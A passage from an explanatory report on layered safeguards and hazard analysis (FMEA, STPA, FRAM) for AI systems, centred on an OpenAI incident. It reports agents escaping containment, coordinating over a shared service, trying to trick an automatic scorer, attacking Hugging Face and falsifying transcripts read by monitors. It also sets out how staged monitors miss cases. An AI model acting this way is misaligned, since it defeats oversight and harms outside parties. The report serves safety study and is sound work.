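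Those layers would probably have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also applied the automatic reviewer to a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results come from the company's tests of its own products.

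As in Anthropic's evaluations, containment was supposed to make up for the missing safeguards, but OpenAI's containment had its own shared weakness. By design, many research workloads accessed the same internal service with the same credential. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found traces of one another there and began using the service as a message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened next. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

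The agents' own restraint was also supposed to be a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task. This would be very surprising if each agent's judgement had been an independent check, but the agents were copies of a small number of models and were reading the same messages. The investigators also picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused to take part, so the models' training had some effect, but the hundreds of agents did not act as independent safeguards.

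Hard tasks had the same effect here as the subtle messages in the retailer example. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way around it, so they might have behaved well in a test with only solvable tasks.

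The failure of one layer may also have weakened another. Agents first escaped containment in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model that later led the attack. Training rewards a model for behaviour that completes its tasks, and OpenAI says that this training reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, which probably made the message board a more obvious idea in July. The beta-factor model treats the layers as fixed, so it does not account for a containment failure during training that affects how the AI model later behaves.

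### What staff noticed and what they decided

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The difficulty was that different people received them.

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it could not find. By 26 May, agents in training had obtained unauthorised internet access. At about that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any decision that followed. The agents' activity continued through June.

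On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity overwhelmed the service late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they blocked the known route and removed the shared credential from new workloads. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

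One team had seen the agents' message board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. But OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Without that knowledge, they dealt only with the compromised server, which they rebuilt. The rebuild happened to erase the board, and agents made a new one on 8 July.

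The staff who watched the training runs and the tool that monitored the network were nominally separate safeguards, and each detected something real. But their findings led to action only if someone judged them serious enough to stop a test or tell the right leader, and OpenAI has since concluded that it needed clearer rules about when to do so. A weakness in a shared escalation process can make any number of detectors ineffective. Another alarm would have had little effect if its warning had been handled like the one on 27 June.

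Press accounts simplify this sequence in different ways. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew of the internet access as far back as late May. One team did know, but the company's account suggests that the leaders who handled the July response had not grasped this. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". For the events of 27 June, "failed to act" fits better than "missed", since staff investigated the alert and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary, published the same day, that they "should have".

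There was also evidence outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and begun testing the site in May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, but researchers told Reuters that the rest appeared to go beyond its August report. They found no evidence that the May attempt led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, but only if a May alert had been handled better than the June alert was.

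The account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own handling of the case, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They let the company redact non-public information, but say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

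The two investigations also seem to differ on whether agents tampered with the records that monitors read. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, so that one command appeared in place of another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The statements may refer to different records. Until this is settled, it would be unwise to count a monitor that reads such transcripts as fully independent of the agents.

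### Whether someone had described the risk beforehand

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that an OpenAI engineer had publicly described the company's precautions against "almost exactly that scenario" two weeks before the escape. The engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a talk on 1 July about sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code. He warned that very capable models might try to take control of the machine they were running on because they were too eager to help. He recommended a strong form of isolation but acknowledged that escape would still be possible.

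The quotations support a narrower claim. Bhardwaj described a single agent attacking its sandbox while trying to do its job, which is part of what happened. In The Stack's account, he did not describe agents that find one another, divide up the work and attack another company. The timing is also less striking because, by OpenAI's later chronology, agents had reached the internet five weeks before the talk, and four days before it the on-call staff had let the test continue.

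The talk shows that people at OpenAI had identified the general hazard and built a safeguard against it, although it did not predict the incident. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the hazard appeared to be covered but was not. After the attack, OpenAI required every workload in the affected environment to use the kind of isolation Bhardwaj had recommended, which suggests that some had not used it before.

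The Stack also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If the report is accurate, this warning is a much closer match than the talk, but The Stack quotes the report only briefly and does not say who gave the warning or what OpenAI did about it.

Jason Keirstead, a security executive whom the site interviewed in July, thought that the environment had not been monitored. He was right that no monitors were reading the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts, according to its August report.

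### What new layers can do

Several of OpenAI's changes reduce the points of failure its safeguards share. The company is adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider infrastructure, so that the failure of either should not be enough for an escape. OpenAI now argues that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. Its monitors must also run on all training and evaluation involving tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

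The new rules for responders may matter more. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, when the monitors rate an alert as severe, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working out which teams must respond to such incidents and who has the authority to stop or restart a run.

In October OpenAI reported that it had run its new monitors on recorded activity from the July incident. Business Today reports that in this replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the real incident, the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. A team that has to reach a decision within half an hour would have ample time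 with 30 hours' warning.

The figure of just over 30 hours is the company's own, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation. It also depends on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI's August chronology puts the agents' first internet access after the rebuild just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to them. The shorter margin better fits a later escape, on the night of 9 July.

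A replay is a generous test because the developers have already seen the behaviour that the monitors are meant to detect. OpenAI had studied the incident for months and had used what it learned to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. A replay also cannot show what people would have done about an alert, only that one would have gone out.

The structure of the new monitoring also needs a different calculation from the one at the start of the section. Diario TI describes a sequence of stages. Cheap probes scan the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can then examine the full history, and for sensitive work a further stage compares it with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. If each stage sees only what the previous one passes on, a harmful case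 has to be caught every time. With three such stages that each catch 90% of harmful cases, the system as a whole catches

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. It misses 27%, far more than any one stage does. The later stages are there to save computing power and spare people from false alarms, and for the purposes of defence in depth the whole sequence is one layer.

To guard against this problem, OpenAI tunes the probes to flag too much rather than too little, and it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. This sample would catch a single unflagged harmful step only one time in 20. But if an agent took 100 harmful steps and the probes missed them all, the chance that at least one would reach the reviewer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, if the system samples each step separately. An attack as long and busy as the one in July would therefore probably reach the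 reviewer, which could still miss it if it had the same blind spot as the probes. Outside evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's earlier monitoring system. The company says that it has fixed those affecting its products, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

A real escape in September is better evidence than the replay. During a training run, a model exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

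Containment failed again, even after the summer's repairs, but an independent layer detected the failure in time for someone to act, as defence in depth intends. However, these figures also come from OpenAI, and they describe one success. A company can count the escapes that its monitors flag, but it will learn of the others only if someone or something else catches them, as Hugging Face did in July.

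## Finding gaps by mapping who controls what

OpenAI learned how its safeguards depended on one another by investigating an attack. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power plants try to learn such things beforehand through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause a loss. Older methods of hazard analysis start from a part that fails. They suit machinery well but tend to miss hazards like the refund assistant's small fraudulent refunds, which can add up while every part works.

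### Starting from a failed part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. Three entries for the refund assistant might look like this.

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | lets a hidden instruction through | the assistant may pay a fraudster |
| Refund cap | allows a payment above 100 dollars | a large refund goes out without a person's decision |
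| Overnight monitor | does not run | staff learn of the day's fraud a day late |

The retailer should know about all three. But h₄, the hazard that refunds of 100 dollars or less add up faster than anyone checks the total, can occur without any part failing, so the table is unlikely to include it no matter how many rows are added.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as "the assistant acts on a hidden instruction", and works back to the failures that could cause it. In this example, the input filter must miss the instruction and the model's refusal training must also fail. Together, these two failures form a minimal cut set, a combination with just enough failures to cause the event.

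A fault tree can therefore show how several safeguards fail together. To draw one for h₄, though, the analyst would have to include "nobody checks the daily total" as a failure. The method allows this, but the analyst would need to have noticed the gap already.

Khlaaf objects instead to the kind of failure these methods assume. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates they can measure. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same fault until somebody changes the design. The software that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander would have shut the engines down early on every descent with the same false signal, so an average failure rate would have been of little use to its engineers.

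Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems, but she says FMEA can properly be used to find component defects within a broader assessment. That limited use is sensible, since the retailer needs to know what happens if the monitor fails to run.

The nuclear industry has combined old and new methods in this way. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) describes HAZCADS, a procedure from two US research organisations that combines fault trees with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. It also cites the US nuclear regulator, which examined several methods and found that there "may not be one preferable method for modeling all digital systems".

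### The four steps of STPA

With STPA, analysts start from losses and treat safety as a problem of control. They draw a control structure, a map of who or what can direct each part of a system and what information comes back to the controller. Then they look for ways each instruction could cause harm. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), trouble between working parts usually comes from software logic, bad timing, wrong assumptions and poor coordination between people and automation.

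One decision at the retailer is enough to show the procedure. Staff who suspect fraud can pause all refunds.

Step 1 is to name the losses and hazards and draw a boundary around what the retailer can change. The boundary includes its staff, its account with a payment service and the assistant, but not the fraudsters or the customers' banks. The two hazards that matter most here are h₄ and h₅ (customers with valid claims don't get their refunds). Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint. For h₄, the constraint is that refunds must never add up faster than someone checks the total.

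Step 2 is the control structure.

| Controller | What it can do | What it directs | What it hears back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | set the returns policy and staff hours | staff and assistant | total refunds, once a month |
| Staff | pause and resume refunds | assistant | the monitor's warnings, once a day |
| Assistant | send a refund | payment service | confirmation of each payment |

Even this small map shows that the staff who can pause refunds never see the total. They see suspicious chats, and the manager sees the total only monthly. Every controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. If an attack consisted of ordinary-looking chats, the staff would believe that refunds were normal.

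In step 3, analysts check each control action for four kinds of mistake. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or not long enough.

| Kind of mistake | Unsafe version of "pause refunds" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Staff leave refunds on while fraudsters collect them | h₄ |
| Given wrongly | Staff pause refunds on a busy but honest day | h₅ |
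| Wrong time or order | Staff pause refunds after the retailer has lost more than it can bear | h₄ |
| Wrong duration | Staff resume refunds before they have blocked the fraudsters | h₄ |
| Wrong duration | Staff pause refunds on Friday evening and forget about them until Monday | h₅ |

As the table shows, a manager who responds to a fraud by telling staff to pause at the first sign of trouble will reduce h₄ but increase h₅. If 1,000 customers a day have valid claims, a pause from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday delays about 2,600 refunds.

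Step 4 is to find loss scenarios, the circumstances that would explain each unsafe action or make a correct one useless. John Thomas, one of the handbook's authors, sorts them by where the loop between controller and system goes wrong:

- Staff have the right information and still decide badly. Someone reads a clear warning but believes that only the manager may pause refunds, and waits for her to arrive.
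- Staff decide on poor information. The monitor checks one chat at a time, so nobody sees the total rising.
- Staff decide correctly, but the command does not get through. The assistant runs on two servers, and the pause reaches only one.
- The command gets through, but the system responds in an unexpected way. The assistant stops paying but goes on accepting claims. Customers who hear nothing ask again, and when refunds resume the assistant pays them twice.

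Each scenario suggests a requirement. The retailer should put in writing who may pause refunds, show those people a running total, have the payment service confirm that payments have stopped, and remove duplicate claims before refunds resume. A team that set out to improve the six existing controls might have missed all of these.

### Does STPA find more?

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared the three methods on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored on average 12% higher for effectiveness than those who used FMEA and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users, so the extra time may explain some of their advantage. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. The results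 favour STPA, but comparing the methods with each other cannot show how many hazards all three missed.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI in *From Silos to Systems*. Their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), is for people with no training in safety engineering. They had earlier compared FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models and found STPA the more structured way to look for sources of harm. STPA also covered hazards from outside the model, such as how a company organises its development work.

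Rismani and colleagues tested the full procedure on three cases: a Dutch hospital model that predicts blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that film-makers use to draw storyboards. For each case, they drew three system boundaries, covering different stages of development and use, and made a control diagram for each boundary.

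The four steps carried over with few changes. Step 1 changed the most, because the losses from AI include not just injury and damage but also things like the loss of privacy or of an artist's creativity. Rismani and colleagues recommend that analysts consult published lists of social harms, industry rules and the people affected.

In the hospital case, an audit of the prediction model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby might still be harmed if a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much. An analyst would find that risk only by examining the model and the doctor together. For the image generators, the analysis of how a company combines a prompt filter, an image model and an output filter identified 16 unsafe control actions. Several involved missing feedback. In one, the product team received no feedback from the output filter, so it could not tell when the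 model's behaviour no longer matched the product's goals.

The most common unsafe control actions across the three cases, however, were malfunctions rather than interactions. An example is an insulin pump that does not release enough insulin. This fits a common view that STPA covers the causes that older methods find as well as others they miss. But any particular team using STPA may still miss a broken part.

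Rismani and colleagues then tried PHASE with graduate students and at workshops, and revised it in response to participants' comments. The trials provide some evidence that newcomers can follow the guideline, but no evidence that it helps them find more hazards.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Two competent analysts may choose different losses, boundaries and controllers. If the retailer's finance department did the analysis, it might leave out h₅, since an unpaid claim looks like a saving. Rismani and colleagues admit that analysts who are free to put people and organisations on the map can also leave them off. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists, which can also help to estimate what all of them missed.

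A diverse group of analysts will still miss some things, because STPA describes all relationships as control and feedback. For example, a night worker might keep quiet about a problem because colleagues would mock a false alarm, and that kind of social pressure is hard to show on a control diagram.

### Reading a plan and watching ordinary work

STPA requires a control structure, but sometimes the analyst has only a written plan, because the system does not exist yet or the analyst is an outsider. C. H. Fleming's 2015 thesis sets out a method for examining such plans, called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). The analyst turns the plan's statements into control loops and checks whether each loop has a controller, an action and feedback. The analyst also checks whether someone holds each safety responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate.

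Suppose the retailer's plan contains the sentence "Refunds may be paused if fraud is suspected." This describes a safeguard without specifying who would suspect fraud, what information they would have, who would pause refunds, and who would resume them. These omissions are easy to miss because a passive sentence can be grammatically complete without naming who acts. An analyst using STECA would record each one as a finding.

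The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), from a 2012 book by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, addresses a different problem. Ordinary variation in people's work can combine into harm, even when a plan names everyone and everyone does a reasonable job. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: what sets it off, what it produces, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it, and what time limits apply. One function's output is often another's input or resource, and variation spreads along those connections.

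At the retailer, the monitor normally flags 40 chats a night, and staff can review 50 in a morning. After Christmas the number of chats doubles, and the monitor flags 80 a night. The monitor is as accurate as before and the staff work at their usual speed, but a backlog grows by 30 chats a day. After ten days, 300 flagged chats are waiting, and staff take six days to reach a new one. Someone who inspected only the monitor or only the staff would find nothing wrong.

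### Three methods applied to an AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues, applies STECA, STPA and FRAM to a developer that lets an AI agent write code for its own systems. They examine the danger that people might no longer be able to constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

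They first considered estimating the probability of such a loss of control but decided against it. No catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and there is no established way to break such a case down into measurable steps. They rejected fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event.

The developer in the analysis is a composite. Carlucci and colleagues assembled it from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws and research. They didn't want to show that an unprotected system is dangerous, so they assumed that the developer had five groups of safeguards:

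- security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and other sensitive resources, including limits on outgoing data
- automated monitors that flag suspicious agent activity, with people reviewing a small share of it
- human review of code before it enters the company's main codebase, and human approval of commands outside a permitted list
- sandboxes or similar restrictions for at least some agents
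- channels for reporting concerns, a team to investigate incidents, and oversight by senior management and the board

Some of the public descriptions were detailed. OpenAI had reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviewing interactions about 30 minutes after they occurred. Anthropic's reviewers read roughly 30 summaries a week.

### Duties without a named owner

For STECA, Carlucci and colleagues wrote the missing plan by merging the public documents. They recorded 21 control relationships among 15 controllers, a mix of people, AI monitors and security tools. Where the sources named no controller or feedback channel, the team marked it as absent rather than guess, but credited the developer with practices that the whole industry takes for granted.

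This produced about 50 findings. The documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so most of the findings there concern whether the arrangements are sufficient. A 30-minute delay may be too long for an agent that works quickly, for example, and a fixed number of reviewers may not keep up with a growing volume of code. The documents contain much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the different teams. Four control actions had no named executor at all:

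- keeping the rules on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, 24 hours

A company may have assigned all four jobs without publishing the names, and the paper does not claim that nobody does them. But the risk assessments and incident reports are legal duties, so outsiders have good reason to expect to see who is responsible for them.

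The public record has a similar gap for the technical restrictions. It lists mechanisms that control access, limit commands, test code for security faults and confine agents to sandboxes, but not who writes the rules that each one enforces. Reviewers examine changes one at a time, so many small exceptions could loosen the rules without any reviewer seeing their combined effect. The refund assistant's monitor has the same weakness when it checks each chat separately.

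The best-known finding is likely to be an imbalance of authority. A senior safety officer may approve temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but the documents name no one who can withdraw a model already in use because confidence in it has fallen. The study's broader claim, that no one has matching authority to reduce deployment, is a little too strong, because its own table of control relationships also gives the safety officer decisions that can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

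Later events suggest that the authority missing from the documents was also missing in practice, at least at one company. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was still working out who could stop or restart a run.

Using a composite developer can also understate the gaps at individual companies. If one company's documents name an owner for a task, the composite has an owner too, even if the other companies' documents name none. A STECA analysis of a single developer could well find more gaps, but it could also fill some of them from internal records, which is a good reason for developers to do the analysis themselves.

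### Eight hazards and a late shutdown

The STPA model was deliberately small. It had three controllers, namely a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent, with the company's codebase underneath them. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards:

1. The AI system has technical permissions beyond what its task requires.
2. AI-generated work enters the codebase without effective independent checks.
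3. Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
4. The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
5. The AI system receives a problem beyond the range for which the developer has validated it.
6. Operations move faster than the people and tools overseeing them can detect trouble and intervene.
7. The system under evaluation influences the tests, monitors or training data that the developer uses to judge it.
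8. Other systems come to depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

Each hazard leads to three constraints: the developer has to prevent the hazardous state, detect and correct it if it occurs, and recover if it has already caused a loss. For the sixth hazard, the correction is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up, much as the retailer could hold every refund for 48 hours.

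The paper works through an example in which the safety team ends an agent's session only after the agent has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the team recognises the danger at once, but its own approval procedure delays the shutdown. In another, the warning sits in a queue. No component fails in either scenario, and a faster shutdown command would not help.

Seven control actions yielded about 250 such scenarios. A language model drafted them, and another instance of it sorted them into 35 general types. The paper warns that using the language model may have skewed which scenarios were considered. Relying on it also shows how much work STPA creates, since even a system model with three controllers produced too many scenarios to usefully describe one by one.

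One of the 35 types is a signal that gets lost before it reaches the person who could act on it. Something close to this happened at OpenAI a month after the paper appeared, when the leaders who responded to the July alert did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. The category is broad enough to fit many incidents, so the match is encouraging but shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

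Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards or scenarios. They argue that without incident histories and figures on how much work reviewers get through, any ranking would look more exact than it was. A developer using the list would have to decide which items to deal with first.

### How working safeguards wear down

For FRAM, the team described the developer's work as six functions. A programmer assigns tasks to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide what enters the codebase, and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions. Two background functions supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies. Carlucci and colleagues then considered what would happen if several functions were at the poor end of their acceptable range at the same time, and found four patterns.

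The first gap is called correlated control drift. The people who set policy shape all four of the main functions at once, through the agent's instructions, its permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds. Over several months, they grant a few permission exceptions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes climbs. Each decision is reasonable, but they make all of them under the same pressures, chiefly productivity, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent, so the safeguards weaken together.

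If drift doubles the miss rate of each of three independent layers from 10% to 20%, the share of problems that gets past all three rises from 0.1% to 0.8% (0.2³), an eightfold increase. Someone who inspects a single layer would see only a doubling. The overall increase would be even larger if drift also made the layers more likely to miss the same problems, as the paper predicts.

Replacing an agent's model with a more capable one can immediately open a gap, because the company's monitors are still calibrated to the old model's behavior. The safeguards will not match the agent until somebody recalibrates the monitors.

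In another pattern, codebase saturation, the agent adds to the code and later reads its own additions as context for new work. Over time, more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent consistently overlooks some kind of fault, the tests that should catch that fault come to have the same blind spot.

The last pattern arises in code review. The agent supplies an explanation along with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent says, instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. If so, hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, but having them read the code before the explanation might.

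The patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur. Hollnagel's method is for studying work as people actually do it, which an analyst has to observe, but the team had only public accounts of how the work should be done. Testing for correlated drift would require records over time, such as the number and age of permission exceptions. The team proposes that developers give these records to an auditor in full and publish only summaries. The team also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology's output varies little, because an AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's and the agent works much faster.

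To its credit, the team reports two patterns it discarded. In the first, an agent would have leaked information through the side effects of its ordinary work, but this proved unrealistic given the safeguards the team had assumed. The second was the gradual decay of the control infrastructure, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software maintenance. These rejections show that the team was willing to drop an idea, although it relied on its own judgement in both cases.

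FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions, an assumption that may not hold for advanced models. An agent that studied its monitors and changed its behaviour to avoid them would break it, and none of the four patterns describes such an agent. OpenAI's agents came close to this in July, when they tried to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

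STPA can better account for such an agent. The 35 types of scenario include a source that fabricates feedback, a blocked agent that finds another route, and an agent that detects a shutdown command and acts before it takes effect. This makes STPA better suited to a developer worried about strategic behaviour. FRAM remains useful for finding what can go wrong when the agent and everyone around it are trying to do a good job.

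## Estimating what a hazard list has missed

A team that finishes a hazard analysis has a list of hazards but doesn't know how many it missed. Checking that every listed hazard has a working control is mostly bookkeeping. To estimate how many hazards are missing from the list, safety engineers can borrow the methods biologists use to estimate how many animals they never caught.

### The coverage matrix

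A coverage matrix has a row for each hazard and a column for each control. Each cell holds the evidence that the control works against that hazard. This standard is stricter than the gap formula's, which counts whatever a control covers by design. The matrix for the refund assistant might look like this, with invented test results.

| Hazard | Refusal training | Input filter | Output filter | Refund cap | Human approval | Overnight monitor |
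|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁: refund above 100 dollars without a person's decision | – | – | – | held 500 of 500 | staff decided all 500 | – |
| h₂: assistant acts on hidden instructions | refused 900 of 1,000 | blocked 900 of 1,000 | – | – | – | flagged 850 of 1,000 |
| h₃: reply discloses another customer's details | – | – | blocked 970 of 1,000 | – | – | no test |
| h₄: small refunds add up unchecked | – | – | – | – | – | – |
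| h₅: valid claims go unpaid | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The rows for h₄ and h₅ are empty, which marks them as the system-level gaps.

The row for h₃ has a single entry. The overnight monitor is designed to cover disclosures too, but nobody has tested it on any, so the output filter is the only control the retailer knows to work. If an update breaks the filter, the retailer may have no protection against disclosures. Testing the monitor would take little effort, although even a good monitor would report a disclosure only after it had happened.

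The row for h₁ has two perfect scores, but both controls depend on the amount the assistant enters. If a customer paid in pounds and the assistant enters 90 without converting it, the cap treats a refund worth more than 100 dollars as a small one, and staff never see it. The three scores for h₂ all come from the same 1,000 messages, which the retailer took from a public collection of known attacks. A new kind of attack might get past every control in the row. It helps to add a column for whatever each row's controls share, such as a data field, a test set or an administrator's password.

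None of this helps with a hazard that has no row.

### Catalogues as checklists

The easiest way to find missing rows is to read somebody else's list. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, is a public database that collects risks from many published frameworks and sorts them by cause and subject. If the retailer's team asked how each risk in it could arise in the refund assistant, they would probably find something they had missed. An entry on discrimination might lead someone to ask which customers can't send a photograph of damaged goods.

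Khoo and colleagues provide a draft register of risks for AI agents, which they describe as a starting point that will need continual updating. They also provide a method for identifying more risks. A team combines each element of its system with each way the element could fail and each kind of harm that could follow, then discards the combinations that make no sense.

Khlaaf objects that catalogues of every possible harm do not show how those harms apply to a particular system, how likely they are there, or how a team could find them. Hazard h₄, for example, exists because this retailer has a 100-dollar cap, 4,000 chats a day and a monitor that runs at night. If a catalogue included "fraud", a team could tick that entry because it has an input filter and be no closer to finding h₄.

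Broad entries can also make a list look more complete than it is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared the risks that companies disclose to US financial regulators with 1,901 AI incidents. It counted an incident as covered if the company had disclosed that type of risk, whether or not the filing described anything like the incident. The paper acknowledges that comparing incidents with the text of the filings would count fewer of them as covered.

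A catalogue's scope also affects what it misses. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked the list against a large collection of incidents and found that 2,394, more than a third, fell outside its scope. They included facial recognition systems that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. The paper attributes the mismatch to how it collected the incidents, which is fair, since OWASP never meant its list to cover such harms. But a company that used only that list could overlook them.

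### Estimating from the overlap between two lists

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can catch 40, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 30 includes 12 marked fish, then about 40% of the fish in the lake are marked. Since the biologist marked 40, the lake holds about 100. This method is called capture–recapture. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that researchers introduced it to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults the inspectors had missed.

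Two teams of hazard analysts can take the place of the two catches. If one team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two lists contain 40 and 30 hazards, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so about 42 are on neither list.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

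- Both teams analyse the same system, and nobody changes it in the meantime.
- The teams work separately, so finding a hazard on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other.
- Each team is equally likely to find any of the hazards.
- Somebody can tell when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard.

Matching decisions alone can change the estimate substantially. If a strict judge accepts only 10 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 120 hazards, 60 of them unlisted. If a lenient judge accepts 14, it falls to 86, with 30 unlisted.

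Teams that think alike produce an estimate that is too low, because they find the same hazards and the large overlap suggests that few others exist. This can happen even if they never speak to each other. Suppose the refund assistant really has 100 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 50 obscure. One team finds 70% of the obvious hazards and 10% of the obscure ones, which makes 40. The other finds 50% of the obvious hazards and 10% of the obscure ones, which makes 30. The lists are as long as before, but on average they now share

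50 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 18

hazards, and the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67. The retailer would conclude that 15 hazards remain unlisted when the true number is 48.

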